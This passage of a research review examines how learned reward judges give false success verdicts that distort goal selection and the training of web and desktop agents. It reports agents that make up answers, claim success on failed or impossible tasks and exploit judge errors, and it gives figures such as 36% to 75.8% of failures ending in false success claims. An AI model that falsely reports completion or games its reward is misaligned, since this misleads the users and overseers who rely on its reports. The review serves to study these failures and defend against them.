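The impossible goals would then receive 57% of the practice that the program assigns by learning progress. A predictor that pools a lot of data should fluctuate less than this, but small errors can add up when there are many more impossible goals than useful ones.

Choosing goals by learning progress does limit how long the agent practises a goal because of false successes. Once the measured success rate levels off at 90%, the estimated progress falls to zero and the agent moves on. By then, the policy has learned the wrong behaviour, and the agent's records show the goal as mastered. If someone later corrected the reward model, the measured rate would drop from 90% to zero and the goal would become a priority again. The renewed practice might help the policy unlearn the behaviour, but it would use more attempts on a goal that the agent can't achieve.

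### Measuring progress with the internal reward

In the supplement to the IMAGINE paper, Colas and colleagues suggested that agents could use their internal reward function to estimate their learning progress on imagined goals. Focusing on goals with high progress might then help agents filter out the ones they can't learn. MAGELLAN supports this second idea, but it uses an exact reward instead of the internal one.

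The suggestion would work well for "grow red lamp" if the classifier always marked the goal as failed. The measured success rate would stay at zero, and the agent could avoid most of the roughly 19,000 episodes that the earlier estimate assigned to growing furniture and supplies. If the classifier instead labeled a growing cat as a growing lamp, the filter would select the goal for extra practice.

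IMAGINE has a further source of false progress that MAGELLAN's exact reward rules out. The agent keeps retraining its classifier, and each update can change how the classifier judges imagined goals. If an update raised the false positive rate on a lamp goal from 5% to 25%, the agent would record 20 points of progress even though its behaviour hadn't changed. To avoid this, a program could store some old attempts and have the current classifier judge both the old and the new ones. Any remaining difference would come from the policy, although the policy could still be exploiting a classifier error.

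Classifier errors also distort measured progress on achievable goals. If the classifier's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay constant, measured progress equals real progress multiplied by TPR − FPR. A cautious classifier that misses 53% of real successes and never reports a false one would show only 47% of the true improvement. The agent might then neglect a goal such as "grow green tree" in favour of one whose improvement appears larger but is false.

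Little-Zoo would be a good environment for measuring these effects. A researcher could train the agent on a learned reward while also recording the true outcomes. Comparing the rewards with the outcomes would show how much of the apparent progress was real and how many attempts the agent made because of false progress.

### Later systems and machine-written rewards

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested learning progress with a learned reward on goals known to be impossible. Carta and colleagues use MAGELLAN to choose goals in Crafter, but their 17 goals come from the game's achievements, and the environment determines success. They assume another mechanism has already produced the goals and their reward functions. They also note that earlier systems routinely use measures of learnability to filter out infeasible goals, a step that depends on correct verdicts.

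False positives could do additional damage in HERAKLES because its success records also determine which skills the agent can combine. A language model plans by choosing subgoals, and a smaller network carries them out. A predictor estimates how likely the smaller network is to achieve each subgoal, and the higher the estimate, the more often that subgoal is available to the planner. If a faulty reward model marked 90% of attempts at an impossible subgoal as successes, the subgoal would be available about 90% of the time, and the planner might build longer plans around a step that never works. This is an inference from the method, since the experiments used exact rewards.

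SIMA 2 comes closer to the missing combination because a Gemini model scores its attempts and its developers mention choosing tasks by likely learning progress.

Romac proposes that a language model could invent new goals and MAGELLAN could filter them before the agent tries any. This would save a lot of practice if MAGELLAN's predictions generalised well. But an environment usually has no built-in test for whether an invented goal has been achieved, so MAGELLAN would still need a source of success judgments to learn from.

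The reward could come from code. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* (2024), a language model writes each goal as a program that computes the reward, and the agent chooses among the goals by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, this method produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, another system that uses language models to generate tasks.

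Unlike a classifier, which can drift during training, a program of this kind stays fixed, but it may not match the goal it is meant to test. Suppose the goal is to grow a lamp, which is impossible. A correct program checks the lamp's size and never gives a reward, so the agent makes no learning progress. A faulty program that checks whether any object has grown does give rewards, and the agent can learn to get them. Filtering by learning progress would discard the correct program and keep the faulty one, so a higher proportion of learnable goals doesn't necessarily mean that more of the rewards are right.

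## Computer-use agents trained on tasks that a model proposed

Agents that operate websites and desktop programs also need either code or a learned judge to decide whether they succeeded. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried both for agents that browse the web. When a language model wrote the success checks as code, it often made up details such as the web address the agent had to reach, so most tasks became impossible to learn. A vision-language model that judged screenshots worked better, but it could count failed attempts as successes.

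### Tasks proposed from a website's name

In PAE's main version, Claude 3 Sonnet writes up to 100,000 tasks before training, often given only a website's name. The agent, a smaller open model, has ten steps to click, type and give an answer. Claude 3 Sonnet then reads the answer and the last three screenshots and judges whether the agent succeeded. The agent learns by imitating every thought and action in the runs judged successful.

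A proposer that has never seen the site can easily ask for something the site doesn't offer. The site may lack a feature, the task may require a login the agent doesn't have, or a shop may not stock the product. Sites also change, and Zhou and colleagues had to drop all the Google Flights and Booking tasks from an existing test set because updates had made them infeasible. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists six common settings in which agents act on things that aren't there, and one of them is goals that look reasonable but can't be achieved.

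PAE prompts a model to propose tasks that people could always complete, without signing in. Zhou and colleagues still found that many of the proposed tasks for OpenStreetMap were too hard or impossible, though they give no percentage. Showing the proposer ten screenshots of the site raised the agent's success on OpenStreetMap test tasks from 19.5% to 21.7%. It made almost no difference on two other sites, where the tasks were simpler.

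People disagreed with the evaluator on 8.6% of individual runs, counting both false successes and missed successes. At worst, if every disagreement were a false success, 28% of the success verdicts would be false for an agent that truly succeeds in 22% of its runs.

### Showtimes on a map that has none

One of PAE's impossible tasks asks for the cinema closest to an address in Chicago, with its current showtimes. OpenStreetMap has no showtimes. The rest of this example is invented, but it follows PAE's training method:

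1. The proposer writes the task because people often look up cinemas on maps.
2. The agent finds a cinema and answers with its name, its address and two made-up showtimes.
3. The evaluator's prompt warns that the agent may well make things up, but the evaluator checks only the name and address and accepts the answer.
4. The agent trains on the whole run, including the made-up times and the thought that it has finished.

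Suppose the agent makes up showtimes in 60 of 100 attempts and reports in the other 40 that the site doesn't list them. If the evaluator accepts 5% of the made-up answers, three runs enter training. The evaluator rejects the 40 honest reports because they don't give the showtimes the task asked for. Every training example from this task then trains the agent to report completion when it hasn't found the answer.

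In PAE as a whole, the feasible tasks seem to have outweighed this effect. The smaller agent's rate of answers with made-up information fell from 37% to 23%, and its success rate on three sites with fixed checks rose from 18.0% to 24.6%. These results don't show how its behaviour changed on impossible tasks.

Rewarding the agent for recognising an impossible task can also reward guessing. WebArena, a set of test websites, includes some tasks whose correct answer is that they can't be done. Zhou and colleagues found that about half of an agent's few successes on two of these sites came from guessing "no" or "N/A".

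### ZeroGUI's stricter judge

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) train agents on desktop and phone applications. GPT-4o receives a screenshot and some example tasks, then proposes up to ten new ones. Its prompt requires tasks that the agent can achieve from the current state, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many proposed tasks fail this requirement. They also have the model write some deliberately infeasible tasks, to which the agent should respond "FAIL".

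The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model. Yang and colleagues labelled some runs by hand, compared several versions of the judge on them, and trained an agent with each version. With voting, the judge evaluates a run four times, and the run counts as a success only if all four verdicts are positive.

| What the judge receives | Precision | Recall | False successes per 100 true successes in the set | Agent's test success |
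|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's own responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

The fourth column is calculated from precision and recall. Leaving out the agent's responses cut false successes by about 43%, probably because the agent often claimed success when it had failed. Voting removed another 40%, along with 17% of the true successes the judge had previously found. The agent still did better on the test, which covered three desktop applications.

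Voting removed 40% of the false successes. It would have removed far more if the four verdicts' errors had been independent, but all four verdicts come from one model, as do LMA3's two checks. Even with voting, 38.5% of the success verdicts were false.

*OSReward* (2026) reports the same weakness across a wide range of judges. Their main error is marking incomplete tasks as complete, because they rely more on the agent's text than on the screen.

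ZeroGUI's training method should filter out some infeasible tasks. The agent attempts each task 64 times, and the program discards the task if every attempt gets the same verdict. As in *GameBoyWorlds*, a single false success keeps an infeasible task in training. If errors are independent, even a 1% false positive rate gives about a 47% chance of at least one false success in 64 attempts.

The method also gives rare successes more weight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. A lone success among 64 attempts gets a value of

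(1 − 1/64) / 0.124 ≈ 7.9,

while each success gets a value of 1 if half the attempts succeed. A lone false success therefore influences the policy almost eight times as much as any single success on a task the agent achieves half the time.

### Learning to answer "FAIL"

In the experiment with three applications, including deliberately infeasible tasks in training raised the agent's accuracy on infeasible test tasks from 22.1% to 41.3%. Its success rate on feasible tasks was also slightly higher, at 25.4% compared with 24.2%.

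But training made the agent worse at recognising infeasible tasks on the full OSWorld benchmark, which has 369 desktop tasks, 30 of them infeasible. Yang and colleagues publish success rates for the full set and for the feasible tasks, so the rate for the other 30 can be calculated.

| Stage of training | Success on feasible tasks | Correct "FAIL" on infeasible tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Before ZeroGUI | 11.3% | about 90% |
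| After practice on generated tasks | 14.7% | about 58% |
| After further practice on the test tasks | 15.8% | about 70% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge lacked the knowledge of particular programs needed to recognise infeasible tasks, and that false positives made the agent overconfident. The original agent may also have scored well on infeasible tasks because it gave up easily, not because it understood them well. Training it to persist could then lower that score even if every reward were correct. Repeating the training with correct rewards would show how much of the drop came from false positives.

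### Correcting the reward or checking the task

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, adjust the reward for the judge's known error rates. They estimate its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) on a separate set of labelled tasks, then replace each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

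If both error rates are 10%, the corrected reward is 1.125 for a success verdict and −0.125 for a failure verdict. Over many attempts, the average corrected reward matches the true success rate. Agents trained separately for each operating system averaged 35.9% success across three benchmarks with corrected rewards and 30.8% with the raw verdicts.

The correction is much less useful for an infeasible task on which the judge is unusually lenient. If the judge accepts 40% of attempts at that task, the average corrected reward is

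(0.40 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.375,

although it should be zero. A false success still earns 1.125, the same as a real one. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest estimating error rates separately for different kinds of task, but this would help here only if someone had already identified the infeasible ones. They used 7,560 synthetic tasks, along with tasks from existing datasets, and don't report how many were infeasible.

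Several other systems try to keep infeasible tasks out of training. *WebFactory* (2026) generates tasks from websites whose pages and data the generator can fully access, so it can check that a product exists before telling the agent to buy it. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) uses copies of websites and tests success with a program that queries each copy's database, so the agent's claims don't affect the reward.

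Such a program can still check the wrong thing. *CUA-Gym* (2026) generates each task together with its starting state and reward code. It has separate agents write the reward code and the example solution, because when one agent writes both, the code tends to check whether the computer-use agent repeated the solution's steps instead of whether it completed the task. In *SCALECUA* (2026), 94.5% of the generated checks ran successfully after filtering by rules, a judge model and trial execution. Removing the judge model caused the largest drop, 32.2%. Neither figure measures how many checks give the right verdict.

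Another option is to accept a task only after a separate agent has completed it. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) do this in *HERA*, a system for testing and improving agents' ability to recognise infeasible tasks. This would remove most infeasible tasks, but also any feasible ones that the separate agent can't complete. In training, that could exclude the tasks a learner would gain most from.

### False claims and wasted attempts in tests

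Other measurements from 2026 cover what agents claim and do during tests, not false rewards in training. They are still relevant because a judge that relies on an agent's account of its work will be misled if that account is false.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts failed runs in which the agent claimed success. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, this happened in 616 of 1,730 failures, or 36%. The share was 45% for airline tasks, 47% for retail and 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer can independently check the system's state. This check may discourage false claims, but telecom tasks also differ in other ways.

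In AppWorld, where agents use personal apps such as email and payments, agents ended 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs by recording a success. This count excludes runs with no recorded outcome and agent designs that always record success when they finish.

Advani also tested whether language-model judges could tell false successes from real ones in tau2-bench. Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best of the five judges scored 0.64. If each method flagged the most suspect 10% of runs, that judge would catch 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier based on word patterns would catch 72%. The judges rated runs as more complete when the agent used confident language, regardless of what had happened.

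The judges' best score in AppWorld was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence because Advani compared false successes there with failures that the agent had admitted. The agent had not completed the task in either group, so even a perfect judge of completion would have no basis for rating them differently.

Most of these failures presumably came from tasks that the agent could have completed. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, test infeasible tasks directly. They ran several agents on a task, identified the tools that every successful run used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed 94.7% of them.

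Each model had instructions to decide whether the task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. The models carried on anyway in 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases. Carrying on used about two to five times as much text as stopping early.

When one model planned and another acted, the pair carried on in 2.6% to 19.6% of cases. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B carried on in 57.8% of cases, but the two pairs in which it was the planner did so in at most 4.1%. Planning may reveal that a tool is missing before the agent starts work. A planner that stops too readily would also produce a low rate, so the same pairs need to be tested on feasible tasks.

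Luo and colleagues' test contains 60 requests, each in one environment where the agent can complete it and another where it can't. Across 20 models, agents correctly declined between 6.7% and 81.7% of the infeasible versions. Adding an instruction about when to decline raised one model's rate from 61.7% to 68.3%, but its success on the feasible versions fell from 68.3% to 63.3%. Repeatedly revising the software around the model, including its prompts, tools and control logic, raised the rate of correct declines to 83.3% and success on the feasible versions to 76.7%.
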